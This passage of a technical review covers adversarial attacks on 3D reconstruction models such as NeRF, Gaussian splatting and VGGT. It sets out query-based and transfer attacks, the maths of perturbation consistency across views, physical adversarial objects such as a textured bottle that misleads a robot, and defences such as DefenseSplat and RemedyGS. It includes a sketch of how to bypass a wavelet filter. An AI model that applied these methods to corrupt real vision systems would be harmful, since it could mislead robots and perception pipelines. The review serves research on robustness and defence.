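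For the two models that estimate positions themselves, part of the drop may come from a shift in the coordinate system. Qiao and colleagues show a case where the scene appears from a clearly wrong viewpoint, which lowers PSNR even if the contents remain recognisable.

### Searching with fewer numbers

A company may offer such a model online without releasing its weights. The attacker can then upload photographs, look at the renderings and compute the loss, but has to estimate the gradient from many attempts. Qiao and colleagues make the search easier by changing only the coarse structure of the photographs. They divide each one into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and apply the discrete cosine transform, which writes a block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. If $B$ is the block and $K$ the matrix of cosines, the strengths of these patterns are

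$$F=K\,B\,K^{\top}$$

The attacker varies only the nine coarsest patterns, a 3-by-3 square in $F$. This reduces the number of values to search from 393,216 to 55,296 for two photographs of 256 by 256 pixels.

In the first of two methods, the attacker draws a random direction $u_m$ in this smaller space and queries the model twice, once with a small step forwards and once with a step backwards. After 40 such directions, the estimate is

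$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2M\sigma}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(L_m^{+}-L_m^{-}\big)\,u_m,\qquad M=40$$

where $\sigma$ is the length of the step and $L_m^{\pm}$ are the losses. A direction that raises the loss gets a positive weight, and one that lowers it counts in reverse. The attacker then converts the estimate back to pixels and takes an ordinary PGD step.

With $M$ random directions in $D$ dimensions, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{M/D}$ when $M$ is much smaller than $D$. In the full pixel space of the example, that is 0.010. Restricting the directions to the coarse patterns would raise the cosine to 0.027 if the whole gradient lay in those patterns. If they contain only a share $q$ of the gradient's squared length, this value is multiplied by $\sqrt q$, so the restriction improves the estimate as long as $q$ exceeds 9/64, or 14%. Qiao and colleagues did not measure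 $q$, but their loss rose higher with the restriction than without it for the same number of samples.

The second method doesn't need gradients. The attacker draws 40 candidate perturbations from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the 20 that do the most damage, then moves the distribution towards them and adjusts its spread.

Both methods ran for 10,000 iterations, which required 800,000 queries for the first and 400,000 for the second to attack one pair of photographs. At ten queries a second, the first would take 22 hours, and at one cent per query it would cost 8,000 dollars. Qiao and colleagues call their methods query-efficient, which is fair compared with a search over all pixels, but an online service would probably notice this many queries. They do not report the minimum number of queries a successful attack needs.

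This table shows the LPIPS distance between the renderings and the real views on RE10K, where a higher value means more damage.

| Model | Clean | White-box PGD | Estimated gradient | No gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat | 0.228 | 0.594 | 0.581 | 0.514 |
| NoPoSplat | 0.165 | 0.692 | 0.417 | 0.549 |
| AnySplat | 0.271 | 0.658 | 0.588 | 0.561 |

An attack using the estimated gradient does almost as much damage to DepthSplat as one using the true gradient. It does less damage to NoPoSplat, against which the gradient-free attack works better. Qiao and colleagues think this is because training NoPoSplat on two datasets makes its gradient harder to estimate, but they do not test this.

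They varied the budget ε on only one scene from each collection, attacking DepthSplat. On the RE10K scene, the estimated-gradient attack left PSNR at 23.65 dB with ε = 2 and reduced it to 5.96 dB with ε = 4. On the DL3DV scene, the same budgets gave 15.61 dB and 9.71 dB. Raising ε from 8 to 16 seemed to improve the RE10K renderings, from 4.38 dB to 7.20 dB, because they turned almost completely white and the real scene contains a lot of white. The method without a gradient also produced a misleading score on this scene. At ε = 8, PSNR was 8.39 dB but SSIM remained at 0.608, which suggests that much of the structure survived even though the brightness was badly wrong.

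### Transfer between feed-forward models

An attacker could avoid the queries by computing the perturbation on a public model and using it on the private one. Qiao and colleagues tried this with all six pairings of their models on RE10K. The victim's PSNR fell by 0.1 to 1.1 dB, a tiny fraction of the drop under white-box PGD. They conclude that perturbations transfer poorly between these models.

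The damage looks slightly worse when measured by LPIPS. Perturbations made on NoPoSplat raised DepthSplat's LPIPS from 0.228 to 0.406, although some of that increase may come from the rendering faithfully reproducing the perturbation itself. Qiao and colleagues used plain PGD on one substitute model at a time. Attacking several substitutes together has long improved transfer in research on image classifiers, but it has not yet been tried on these reconstruction models.

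In AdvSplat, only the six transfer tests used a perturbation made with a model other than the victim. The query attacks succeed without access to the victim's weights, but they adapt to the victim using hundreds of thousands of its outputs. Poison-splat and PoInit-of-View don't need these outputs because they exploit procedures that many systems share, respectively the rule for splitting ellipsoids and the matching of points between photographs. Each feed-forward model has learned its own way of finding depth and position, so a perturbation that corrupts one model's output may not corrupt another's.

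### Perturbations for many views in one pass

VGGT (the Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer) takes anything from one photograph to a long sequence and predicts the camera positions, a depth map for each photograph and a point map, which gives the 3D position of the surface seen at each pixel. PGD attacks on VGGT succeed, but they take 25 to 200 seconds per scene, which is too slow for a moving camera. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* replaces PGD's repeated steps with a trained network, MVAP-G, which produces perturbations for all the photographs in 50 to 500 milliseconds.

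MVAP-G cuts each photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each patch by a vector. To coordinate the photographs, it compares the patches of each view with those of every view, including its own. If $z_t$ contains the vectors of view $t$, each has length $D$ and there are $T$ views, the update is

$$A_t=\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{z_t z_k^{\top}}{\sqrt D}\Big)z_k$$

The softmax turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, so a patch showing a chair leg collects information mostly from similar patches in other views. After several such layers, another part of the network turns the vectors into a colour change for every pixel, which is then clipped to stay within the budget.

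The training loss for the attack is the average distance of VGGT's predicted points $P$ from the origin of the coordinate system:

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\|p\|_2$$

Training lowers this distance, so the best perturbation makes the whole scene collapse towards a single point. A second loss penalises visible changes. The researchers first trained MVAP-G on single photographs and then on groups of two to ten views from seven 3D datasets, which took about 20 days on one consumer graphics card. The attacker can then attack any number of new scenes without retraining.

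The results for point maps are Chamfer distances between the points that VGGT predicts from clean and from altered photographs:

| Attack | LLFF, 1 view | LLFF, 8 views | LLFF, 25 views | CO3D, 8 views | CO3D, 25 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.912 | 0.941 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.672 |
| One fixed pattern (UAP) | 0.940 | 0.980 | 1.043 | 0.671 | 0.659 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 1.842 | 1.817 | 1.925 | 1.958 | 2.00 |
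| MVAP-G | 1.975 | 1.857 | 1.910 | 2.011 | 2.047 |

MVAP-G does about as well as PGD in a small fraction of the time. PGD is slightly ahead with 25 LLFF views, contrary to the paper's claim that MVAP-G is the strongest attack in every setting. The comparison also stops PGD at 20 steps, although the paper's curves show the loss still falling after 25.

The attack's steady strength from 1 to 25 views is harder to interpret, because once all the points have collapsed to the origin, the distance depends only on the shape of the clean scene and a stronger attack cannot raise it much further. A test with 32 photographs gives better evidence that the exchange between views matters. Without the exchange, VGGT recovered recognisable fragments of the scene. With only one to four views, adding the exchange raised the mean distance only slightly, from 1.68 to 1.75.

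The predicted depth maps and camera positions also became much worse, although the training loss used only the points. The paper attributes this to the shared network that feeds all three predictions. It shows the depth errors in example maps and reports the effect on camera positions as an average over 100 CO3D scenes with eight views each. This evidence is less detailed than the evidence for the point maps, but the decline is plausible because a scene squeezed into one point is incompatible with correct depths.

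The paper's main text gives no value for ε. An ε of 8 levels would guarantee a PSNR of at least 30.1 dB, but the altered photographs have a mean PSNR of 29.8 dB, so ε must have been somewhat larger than in most of the NeRFool and AdvSplat tests.

Training MVAP-G requires VGGT's weights and gradients, so the attack is white-box, even though the trained network can run without them. Those weights are public, and other researchers have built mapping and tracking systems on VGGT. An attacker could prepare an attack on such a system without access to it, provided that it still uses weights close to the released ones. All the reported tests use VGGT itself, and Qiao and colleagues found weak transfer, so there is little reason to expect the same damage in a separately trained model.

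## Why perturbing several views differs from perturbing one image

An attacker who perturbs a single image can set every pixel independently. Twenty-five photographs of a room have 25 times as many pixels, but pixels in different photographs often show the same spot, and the victim's software combines them. Depending on how it combines them, differences between the photographs can cancel out, survive, or cause most of the corruption in the 3D scene.

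### One surface point in 25 photographs

Suppose $K$ photographs show a surface point whose true level in one colour channel is $c$, and the attacker changes that level by $\delta_k$ in photograph $k$. A per-scene model that gives the point a single colour $\hat c$ chooses the value with the smallest squared error:

$$\hat c=\arg\min_z\sum_{k=1}^{K}(z-c-\delta_k)^2\quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat c-c=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta_k$$

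The error in the fitted colour is the mean of the perturbations $\delta_k$ over the $K$ photographs. If each $\delta_k$ is +8 or −8 levels, independently and with equal probability, the mean has a standard deviation of $8/\sqrt K$, which is 1.6 levels for $K=25$. If all 25 perturbations are +8, the error is the full 8 levels. Changing only five photographs by +8 and leaving the other 20 clean also gives an error of 1.6 levels, so an attacker who controls a fifth of the photographs can cause as large an error as one who perturbs all of them at random.

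Partial agreement already helps. If any two of the changes have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation is

$$8\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}}$$

For $\rho=0.1$ and $K=25$ this is about 3 levels, and adding more photographs can never bring it below 2.5.

The perturbations have to change each point on the object's surface in the same way in every photograph. A universal 2D pattern doesn't do this, because the handle of a mug appears at different pixels in each photograph and so receives a different piece of the pattern. This explains why such patterns, like separate perturbations, disappeared when Jiang and colleagues retrained a NeRF on them. The derivation also gives roughly the right size of effect. They used ε = 32, and if a point on the object appears in half of the 100 training photographs, independent changes leave $32/\sqrt{50}$, or about 4.5 levels, which is below the 8 levels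 at which their own consistent attack barely worked.

Making the perturbation agree across views constrains the attack, because one value for a surface point has to work in all 25 views. At ε = 16, storing surface points from four photographs instead of three lowered NeRFail's success rate after retraining from 63% to 53.5%, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that conflicts between views caused the drop. The evidence for this explanation is thin, since the same change left the attack's success rate on the original photographs at 100%.

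### Colours and surfaces that absorb the difference

The derivation assumes that the point has the same colour from every direction, that the model matches it to the correct pixels, and that all photographs have equal weight. With unequal weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, the standard deviation becomes $8\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}$. If one photograph has half the weight and 24 share the rest, the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to 4.1 levels. GaussTrap exploits unequal weighting by using at least 45% of its training steps on the planted view.

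The averaging also depends on the use of squared error. Gaussian splatting mostly minimises absolute error, for which the best single colour is the median. If every change is exactly +8 or −8, the median of 25 changes is also +8 or −8, so the changes don't average out. However, the loss is almost flat between those two values, so its smaller second term, based on SSIM, can still move the colour somewhere in between. In the Poison-splat experiments, roughening each photograph separately lost part of its effect, which suggests that splatting also does some averaging.

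Colour that varies with direction weakens the averaging much more. Suppose the model can build a point's colour from $p$ fixed functions of the viewing direction. If the cameras are spread widely enough to tell these functions apart, a least-squares fit to independent changes has an average variance, at the photographed viewpoints, of

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Var}(\hat c_k)=\frac pK\cdot 8^2$$

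Splatting has 16 such functions, so with 25 photographs the typical error is 6.4 levels, though it should be lower for a real ellipsoid, which covers many pixels. The fitted colour now follows the separate perturbations fairly closely instead of averaging them. If an attacker changes only one photograph, the share of the change that survives at that viewpoint is, on average, the same ratio $p/K$. With 200 photographs this is 8%, which is consistent with Ke and colleagues' failed attempt to plant an object by pasting it into a single photograph.

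A NeRF can fit the rest of the perturbation by changing the scene's geometry. If only one camera sees a floating speck, then $K=1$ for that speck, and its colour can match that camera's photograph exactly without affecting the others. The points that StealthAttack adds are useful because they avoid the averaging in this way. A NeRF can also create such specks by itself during training, which may be why the models attacked with IPA-NeRF reproduced their altered training photographs well but did worse on test views.

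### Models that compare the photographs

A generalizable NeRF fits no colour to the new scene's photographs and instead checks whether their features match. Take a point on a real surface where four views all have the feature value $f$, and let the attacker shift the values by $a_k$. The network then receives

$$\text{mean}=f+\frac14\sum_k a_k,\qquad \text{variance}=\frac14\sum_k a_k^2-\Big(\frac14\sum_k a_k\Big)^2$$

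If all four shifts are $+a$, the variance stays at zero and the point still looks like part of a surface. If two are $+a$ and two are $-a$, the mean stays the same but the variance rises to $a^2$, so the views no longer match. The second perturbation does more damage here, even though averaging would erase it. This simplifies a network such as IBRNet, which compares features rather than colours, but it shows why an attack on matching need not survive averaging.

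The attacker still has to coordinate the source views, but only at the places that line up along the rays of a target view. This is consistent with the fact that Fu and colleagues' perturbations failed to transfer to other target views. Even NeRFool+ does not require a wall to have the same altered colour in every source view.

### When the changes have to agree

The published attacks fall roughly under three conditions:

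- Agreement is needed when a per-scene model is fitted to the photographs and the attacker wants the change to appear in most renderings.
- Disagreement is useful when the attacker wants the fitting to fail, or wants one view to show something that the others do not.
- Agreement is unnecessary when a trained network reads the photographs directly and the attacker can corrupt how it compares them.

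| Attack | Condition | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| NeRFail | Agreement needed | Well: separate changes vanish |
| Poison-splat | Agreement needed | Fairly well: separate changes add fewer ellipsoids |
| Bent photographs | Disagreement useful | Plausible, but nobody tested a consistent bend |
| PoInit-of-View | Disagreement useful | Well, although the mechanism is broken matching |
| PatchPoison | Disagreement useful | Partly: the patches agree in the image |
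| StealthAttack | Disagreement useful | Partly: the added points do most of the work |
| IPA-NeRF | Disagreement useful | Poorly: it seems to need both |
| NeRFool, Horváth and Józsa's attack | Agreement unnecessary | Well |
| AdvSplat | Agreement unnecessary | Well |
| MVAP-G | Agreement unnecessary | Less well with many views |

*PatchPoison* fits this pattern only partly, because its checkerboards match from one image to the next even though the camera has moved. *PoInit-of-View* attacks a pipeline that ends in per-scene fitting, but the damage occurs earlier, when COLMAP compares the photographs. In that respect, it resembles an attack on a generalizable model.

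IPA-NeRF is the hardest attack to classify. It renders all its altered photographs from one copy of the model, so they probably share a faint false structure, which is meant to make one view inconsistent with the rest.

In MVAP-G, letting the network exchange information between photographs made little difference with one to four photographs but clearly helped with 32. One possible reason is that VGGT can use the views that still match when the perturbations in the others are poorly coordinated.

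None of these conditions applies to attacks that edit a finished model, such as AdvIRL, because the attacker has no separate photographs to reconcile.

The classification implies that forcing NeRFool's perturbations to agree on every surface point, using NeRFail's mapping from pixels to points, should weaken its attack on a generalizable NeRF, even though the same restriction lets NeRFail's attack survive training. This prediction would be easy to test, but nobody appears to have done so.

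### One texture for every camera

Physical attacks had to solve the problem of agreement before NeRF existed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted an object that a classifier would mislabel from any angle. Earlier perturbations often stopped working after a small change of viewpoint. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), includes the changes of viewpoint in the optimisation:

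$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb E_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^*\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the object's original texture, $x'$ the altered one and $y^*$ the label the attacker wants. Each $t$ is a combination of pose, distance and lighting drawn at random from a distribution $T$. LAB is a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the attacker avoids visible changes. At every step the attacker renders the object in a new batch of poses and averages their gradients.

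For a fixed pose and fixed lighting, the rendering can be written as $t(x)=Mx+b$, where the matrix $M$ specifies which texture pixels contribute to each image pixel and $b$ holds the background. If the attacker changes the texture by $\delta$, view $k$ changes by

$$t_k(x+\delta)-t_k(x)=M_k\,\delta$$

Every view has its own $M_k$ but the same $\delta$, which makes the perturbation 3D-consistent. NeRFail's weighted averages over stored surface points have the same linear form, so NeRFail can be seen as applying EOT's single texture to the training photographs. Unlike in EOT, the perturbation must also remain effective after a NeRF is trained on those photographs.

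Athalye and colleagues made textures for ten 3D models, with 20 target labels each. Over 100 random poses per texture, the classifier Inception v3 gave the target label 83.4% of the time on average, though the rate varied widely between textures. For 1,000 flat images, the average rate was 96.4%, over a narrower range of transformations. They write that 3D objects generally need larger perturbations than flat images. The mean colour distance per pixel was about a hundred times as large for the objects, but they chose $\lambda$ differently in the two tests, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much more perturbation is needed to fool the classifier from many views.

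They then had two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, 3D-printed in colour and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was correct in two. It labelled the baseball an "espresso" in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and was correct in ten. It always classified the unaltered prints correctly. Two objects are a small sample, but they show that a fixed pattern on a surface can fool a classifier from many directions.

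### Objects optimised through a NeRF

EOT needs a renderer that is differentiable with respect to the texture. A NeRF provides one and can be built from photographs of a real object, so later attacks such as ViewFool used NeRFs as tools. *Adv3D* (Li, Lian and Chen, 2023) optimised the texture of a car to hide surrounding objects from the 3D detectors used in self-driving research. It represented the car as a NeRF, kept its shape fixed, and left the viewing direction out of the network's inputs, so the car's colours could not vary with the angle. Planted illusions rely on that variation, which an attacker using ordinary paint could not produce.

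The optimisation rendered the car in random poses, pasted it into street photographs and lowered the detector's confidence in every object. On photographs not used in the optimisation, the mean average precision of the detector BEVDet (a score from 0 to 1 for finding objects and placing them correctly) fell from 0.307 to 0.132. Pasting in the car with its normal texture already lowered the score to 0.234, because the car hid other objects and detecting it counted as an error. About two-fifths of the drop is therefore not due to the adversarial texture.

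Li and colleagues claim that the attack works in every pose because it causes a relative drop of more than 30% at every tested position and rotation, but the normal car already causes an average drop of 24%. Their results for single parts are also puzzling. An adversarial texture on the rear alone gave a score of 0.151, nearly as low as covering the whole car, although the rear should face away from the camera in about half of the random rotations.

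There is better evidence that the texture works on different detectors. Textures made against four other detectors lowered BEVDet's score to between 0.140 and 0.148, well below its score with the normal car. These scores all come from renderings of the car pasted into street scenes. Li and colleagues say that the lighting on the car does not match the street, and they expect this mismatch to cause problems in the real world.

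*Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (2023) describes TT3D, which starts from photographs of an object and is meant to make classifiers give it a chosen label. It uses a grid-based NeRF, with one grid of features for geometry and another for texture. The Marching Cubes algorithm extracts a surface mesh, and the attacker then continues optimising the NeRF's parameters. A mesh suits a physical attack because 3D printers work from surfaces and cannot print a density that varies through space.

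### A bottle that attracts a robot

By 2026 researchers had applied the same approach to robots whose cameras move with them. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network that turns pictures from a camera on a robot's wrist into movements. They used EOT to optimise the texture of a mustard bottle so that the robot would reach for it instead of a soup can. Pulling the robot towards the bottle also keeps the bottle in view. When they tried only to disrupt the movement, the robot almost never went to the bottle and failed to reach the can in just 15% of the simulated runs, apparently because it recovered once the bottle was out of view.

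They compared a 3D object with a flat patch optimised in the same renderer. The table shows how often the robot went to the adversarial object in simulation, by viewing angle.

| Viewing angle | Flat patch | 3D object |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73.0% | 78.0% |
| 30–40° | 46.4% | 64.0% |
| 60–70° | 15.0% | 40.0% |
| 70–90° | 10.6% | 34.2% |
| Mean over all ranges | 39.9% | 57.9% |

Each spot on the flat patch has one colour, as does each spot on the object that Lee and colleagues call viewpoint-consistent, so both are consistent in the sense used in the averaging derivation. The object has an advantage because some of its surface always faces the camera. A flat patch seen from 80° away from head-on fills only $\cos 80°$, or 17%, of the area it fills when seen head-on.

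Distance adds a further difficulty because fine details blur together when the camera is far away. A pattern tuned for close views can therefore be useless at the start of the camera's approach. Optimising the pattern on distant views first and close views later gave a success rate of 80.4% over all distances, compared with 73.7% for a random mixture and 67.0% for the reverse order. The same problem would arise for a pattern meant to survive reconstruction from photographs taken at different distances.

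### What lighting and occlusion add

A painted object is consistent by construction because the paint stays the same while the cameras move. The attacker doesn't need camera positions, a mapping from pixels to points, or access to anyone's files. The pixel values still vary, and a simple model of a matt surface shows how. If a point with paint level $x$ is visible in photograph $k$, its recorded level is

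$$I_k=g_k\,x+h_k$$

where $g_k$ is the strength of the light on that spot and $h_k$ is light added by haze or the camera. Changing the paint by $\delta$ changes the photograph by $g_k\delta$. Athalye and colleagues let the brightness factor vary from 0.5 to 2 for their printed objects, so a paint change of 8 levels would appear as anything from 4 to 16. All these changes have the same sign, and averaging over photographs cannot cancel them. Overexposure can, because a pixel already at 255 cannot get brighter. They also varied each colour channel separately to allow for errors by the printer, but EOT gives no guarantee for conditions outside the chosen distribution.

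Occlusion in some of the photographs need not weaken an attack on a radiance field. If only ten of 25 cameras see a painted point and the model recovers the geometry correctly, it fits the point's colour to those ten photographs, and the error is still the full $\delta$. A classifier or robot, by contrast, receives fewer altered pixels when something covers the object.

Lee and colleagues tested both effects on a real robot, with a printed cube and cylinder in two settings. Under normal conditions, the robot went to the adversarial object in 60% and 73% of trials in one setting and 50% and 53% in the other. When other things covered 40% to 70% of the object, the rates were 43% and 37%. Under steady dim or bright light, the rates were between 47% and 57%, but changing light from a monitor lowered them to 37% and 33%. The monitor's light probably varies across the object, which distorts the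 pattern instead of just scaling its brightness. The main tests had 30 trials for each object and setting, so a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way, and the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The paint on a physical object is the same in every photograph, so such objects suit attacks that need a consistent perturbation across views. They cannot be used to perturb each source view separately, which is what NeRFool does. An object with a repeating shape or pattern can still cause inconsistency between views indirectly, as with the kaleidoscopic disc that misleads the estimation of camera positions.

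The averaging derivation predicts that a pattern like the one on the turtle would carry over from unedited photographs into a NeRF and mislead a classifier given the renderings, if the reconstruction is sharp enough to keep the pattern's details. The turtle, car and robot experiments did not test this, because none of them involved fitting a NeRF to photographs of the altered object.

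## Defences and how well they were tested

A generalizable NeRF can learn to tolerate perturbed photographs by training on them. Fu and colleagues tried this with two of the models that NeRFool had damaged. At each training step, an attack perturbs the source views, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to undo the harm:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{r\in\mathcal R}\big\|\hat C(r,f^{\mathrm{adv}}_{\theta,\Delta})-\hat C(r,f^{\mathrm{clean}}_{\theta})\big\|_2^2$$

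As written, this formula would reward a model that renders every scene in the same grey, because its attacked and clean renderings would be identical. The training presumably also keeps the usual comparison with real photographs.

Fu and colleagues applied adversarial training at two stages. In pretraining, they trained GNT on perturbed source views from many scenes, using a single PGD step at ε = 8 for the inner attack. In fine-tuning, they trained an already trained model further on perturbed photographs of one scene. They then attacked the models using NeRFool with four source views and ε = 8. The table compares ordinary with adversarial training, with results averaged over four LLFF scenes for pretraining and all eight for fine-tuning.

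| Model and stage | Clean PSNR (dB), ordinary → adversarial | Attacked PSNR (dB), ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| GNT, pretraining | 25.40 → 24.43 | 15.11 → 22.04 |
| GNT, fine-tuning | 27.35 → 27.75 | 12.40 → 26.93 |
| IBRNet, fine-tuning | 26.05 → 25.73 | 12.56 → 25.39 |

Pretraining raised the score under attack on "fortress" from 14.62 dB to 25.01 dB. It lowered clean quality in all four scenes, by 2.2 dB on "flower" and by 0.9 dB or less on the others. Fine-tuning looks even better. On "fern", for example, it raised IBRNet's score under attack from 13.93 dB to 23.57 dB. GNT's clean score on "room" fell from 33.56 dB to 32.73 dB, although Fu and colleagues write that fine-tuning improved GNT's clean renderings in every scene. They suggest that it does so because the perturbations act as extra training data and reduce overfitting.

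Adversarial pretraining and adversarial fine-tuning are hard to compare directly, because fine-tuning improves a model's renderings of a scene even without an attack. A fairer measure is the drop in score that the attack causes. On the four scenes used in both tests, NeRFool lowered GNT's score by 2.4 dB after adversarial pretraining and by 1.2 dB after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with 10.3 dB for the ordinary pretrained model.

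### Trusted photographs and the choice of test attack

Adversarial fine-tuning needs unaltered photographs of the scene, because the inner attack adds its perturbation to them and the loss compares the model's output with a correct picture. But someone who has such photographs can use them as the source views, which leaves NeRFool nothing to perturb. The defence makes more sense for a museum that fine-tunes on its own pictures and later accepts source views from visitors. It does not help someone who downloads a collection that may already contain perturbed photographs, since the model would learn from the attacker's pictures. Pretraining does not need unaltered photographs of the scene, so its smaller gain is more relevant when the photographs come from strangers.

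Fu and colleagues tested the defended models only against NeRFool, at the perturbation budget used in training and with one target view at a time. They do not report results for NeRFool+, for a larger budget or for adversarial patches. They do not say whether they recomputed the perturbations on the defended weights, though NeRFool as defined would do so. If they did, the attack was white-box and took far more steps than the one used in pretraining, so it was a reasonable first test.

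Training can also distort a model's gradients so that a gradient-based attack misses harmful perturbations that still exist. To check for this with little compute, one could apply perturbations made on the undefended model or search without gradients, as AdvSplat does. If either did more damage than NeRFool, the scores in the table would overstate the protection.

### Filtering out fine detail

Gaussian splatting fits each scene from scratch, so there is no shared network to train in advance. In *DefenseSplat*, Qiao and colleagues therefore clean the photographs before fitting. They defend against Poison-splat, the attack that roughens photographs to increase the number of ellipsoids.

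Qiao and colleagues first looked for the part of the image that the attack disturbs most. They used a wavelet transform, which splits an image into four smaller ones. One, called LL, holds the coarse content, and the other three hold fine horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. They then matched distinctive points between images from neighbouring cameras, separately for coarse and fine content, and calculated the share of points that matched. On Mip-NeRF 360, the attack lowered this share from 46.1% to 43.6% in the coarse content and from 37.8% to 30.4% in the fine detail. In the scenes "Train" and "Truck", the relative loss in the coarse content grew from 2% to 19% as the perturbation budget increased from ε = 16 to ε = 64.

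The defence then has four steps:

1. Split each photograph into its four wavelet components.
2. Set the three components with fine detail to zero.
3. Rebuild the photograph from the coarse component alone.
4. Fit the splatting model to the rebuilt photographs, with an extra loss against needle-shaped ellipsoids.

With the Haar wavelet, the simplest one, steps 1 to 3 replace each block of 2 by 2 pixels with its average. If the attack has changed a flat block at level 100 into a checkerboard of 116 and 84, averaging restores the level to 100. This removes the perturbation, along with any real detail at that scale.

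The loss in step 4 deals with false textures that survive the filter. Fitting tends to represent them with long, thin ellipsoids, so the loss penalises uneven axes:

$$L_{\mathrm{scale}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(\nu-\tau)$$

Here $\nu$ is the normalised variance of an ellipsoid's three axis lengths, and the ReLU makes the loss zero below the threshold $\tau$. If normalising means dividing by the squared mean, $\nu$ is 0 for a sphere, about 0.5 for a very flat disc and about 2 for a needle. A threshold between 0.5 and 2 then penalises needles but not discs, which is useful because flat discs represent walls and tables well.

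On Mip-NeRF 360 at ε = 16, the full defence reduced the number of ellipsoids from 5.91 million to 2.16 million and the fitting time from 61 to 34 minutes. PSNR rose from 25.18 dB to 27.47 dB, still 1.6 dB below a fit to clean photographs. The next table varies the perturbation budget, and each cell gives the value without and then with the defence. Qiao and colleagues label these results as Tanks & Temples, but they seem to cover only two scenes, "Train" and "Truck", because the averages at ε = 16 exactly match the averages for those two.

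| ε | Ellipsoids (millions) | Peak memory (GB) | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.17 → 0.96 | 8.6 → 5.4 | 24.03 → 25.03 |
| 32 | 3.24 → 1.19 | 11.5 → 5.8 | 20.36 → 23.61 |
| 64 | 4.07 → 1.71 | 12.4 → 7.0 | 15.55 → 19.38 |

DefenseSplat limits the amount of computation at all three perturbation budgets, but its image quality is poor at the largest. At that budget, Difix3D+, which cleans images with a diffusion model, had almost the same PSNR as DefenseSplat and better SSIM and LPIPS.

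### The price for honest users

A service that filters every upload also degrades clean photographs. DefenseSplat lowered their PSNR by 0.27 dB on Mip-NeRF 360, 0.73 dB on Tanks & Temples and 2.95 dB on LLFF, where the squared error nearly doubled. Qiao and colleagues used LLFF photographs at a quarter of their resolution, so a block of 2 by 2 pixels covers much more of the scene, which probably explains the larger loss.

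They argue that little is lost because the coarse component holds over 95% of the image's energy. But most of an image's energy comes from its overall brightness and large shapes, so a photograph can lose all its fine texture and still keep 95% of its energy.

To spare real texture, an optional version of the filter keeps fine detail wherever it matches the detail in a neighbouring view. This raised PSNR on attacked photographs by only 0.02 dB. Poison-splat is designed to make its speckles match between views, so a match is a weak sign that a detail is real.

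### An attack that knows about the filter

Qiao and colleagues also tested an "adaptive attack" taken from the work on RemedyGS, another defence. It maximises

$$S_{\mathrm{TV}}(V_{\mathrm{poi}})+\beta\,I(V_{\mathrm{cln}};V_{\mathrm{poi}})$$

where $S_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation of the poisoned photographs and $I$ is the mutual information between clean and poisoned ones, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. The second term makes the perturbation harder to notice, but nothing in the objective refers to the wavelet filter.

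The filter saved the server's memory but could not repair even the damage this attack did to the customer's reconstruction. With $\beta=1$, the filter cut the number of ellipsoids for a synthetic chair from 890,000 to 201,000, below the 440,000 for clean photographs. PSNR rose only from 30.14 dB to 30.31 dB, compared with 39.08 dB for clean photographs, and SSIM was 0.41 instead of 0.99. Qiao and colleagues ran the attack for 36,000 steps and describe this setting as severe.

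An attack designed for the filter would increase the total variation that remains after filtering. The filter is linear, so gradients pass through it easily. If the filter uses the Haar wavelet, an attacker can add or subtract 16 levels across whole 2-by-2-pixel blocks that match the ones the filter averages, and the filter will remove none of the perturbation. By the definition of total variation, a checkerboard of such blocks has about 60% of the variation of a checkerboard of single pixels. Coarser speckles should need fewer ellipsoids, so the attack would lose some strength, but DefenseSplat's tests do not show how much.

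### Blurring, capping and purifying

Lu and colleagues claimed that simple measures would not easily stop Poison-splat. The tests of RemedyGS include two such measures: blurring every photograph and capping the number of ellipsoids.

RemedyGS uses two trained networks, a detector and a purifier. The detector has four convolutional layers and labels each uploaded photograph as clean or poisoned. Photographs labelled as poisoned then go through the purifier, an encoder and decoder meant to restore the original. For training data, Li and colleagues attacked 320 scenes with Poison-splat and paired the clean images with the poisoned ones. A third network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish purified photographs from clean ones, and the purifier is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as clean, which discourages blurry output. On the chair, the discriminator raised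 PSNR by 0.4 dB, and shortcuts that add early features back in the decoder raised it by 2.9 dB.

A third defence, from *Spectral Defense Against Resource-Targeting Attack in 3D Gaussian Splatting* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), removes ellipsoids that represent unusually fine detail during fitting. The table shows Poison-splat at its usual strength on Mip-NeRF 360, without and with each defence. The last column covers only the "bonsai" scene, which all three groups report.

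| Defence | Ellipsoids (millions) | Peak memory (GB) | PSNR on "bonsai" (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 7.04 → 1.70 | 24.0 → 9.1 | 27.00 → 29.99 |
| Cap on ellipsoids | 7.04 → 3.77 | 24.0 → 13.2 | 27.00 → 24.97 |
| RemedyGS | 7.04 → 2.50 | 24.0 → 10.6 | 27.00 → 31.32 |
| DefenseSplat | 5.91 → 2.16 | 21.0 → 11.4 | 27.38 → 30.78 |
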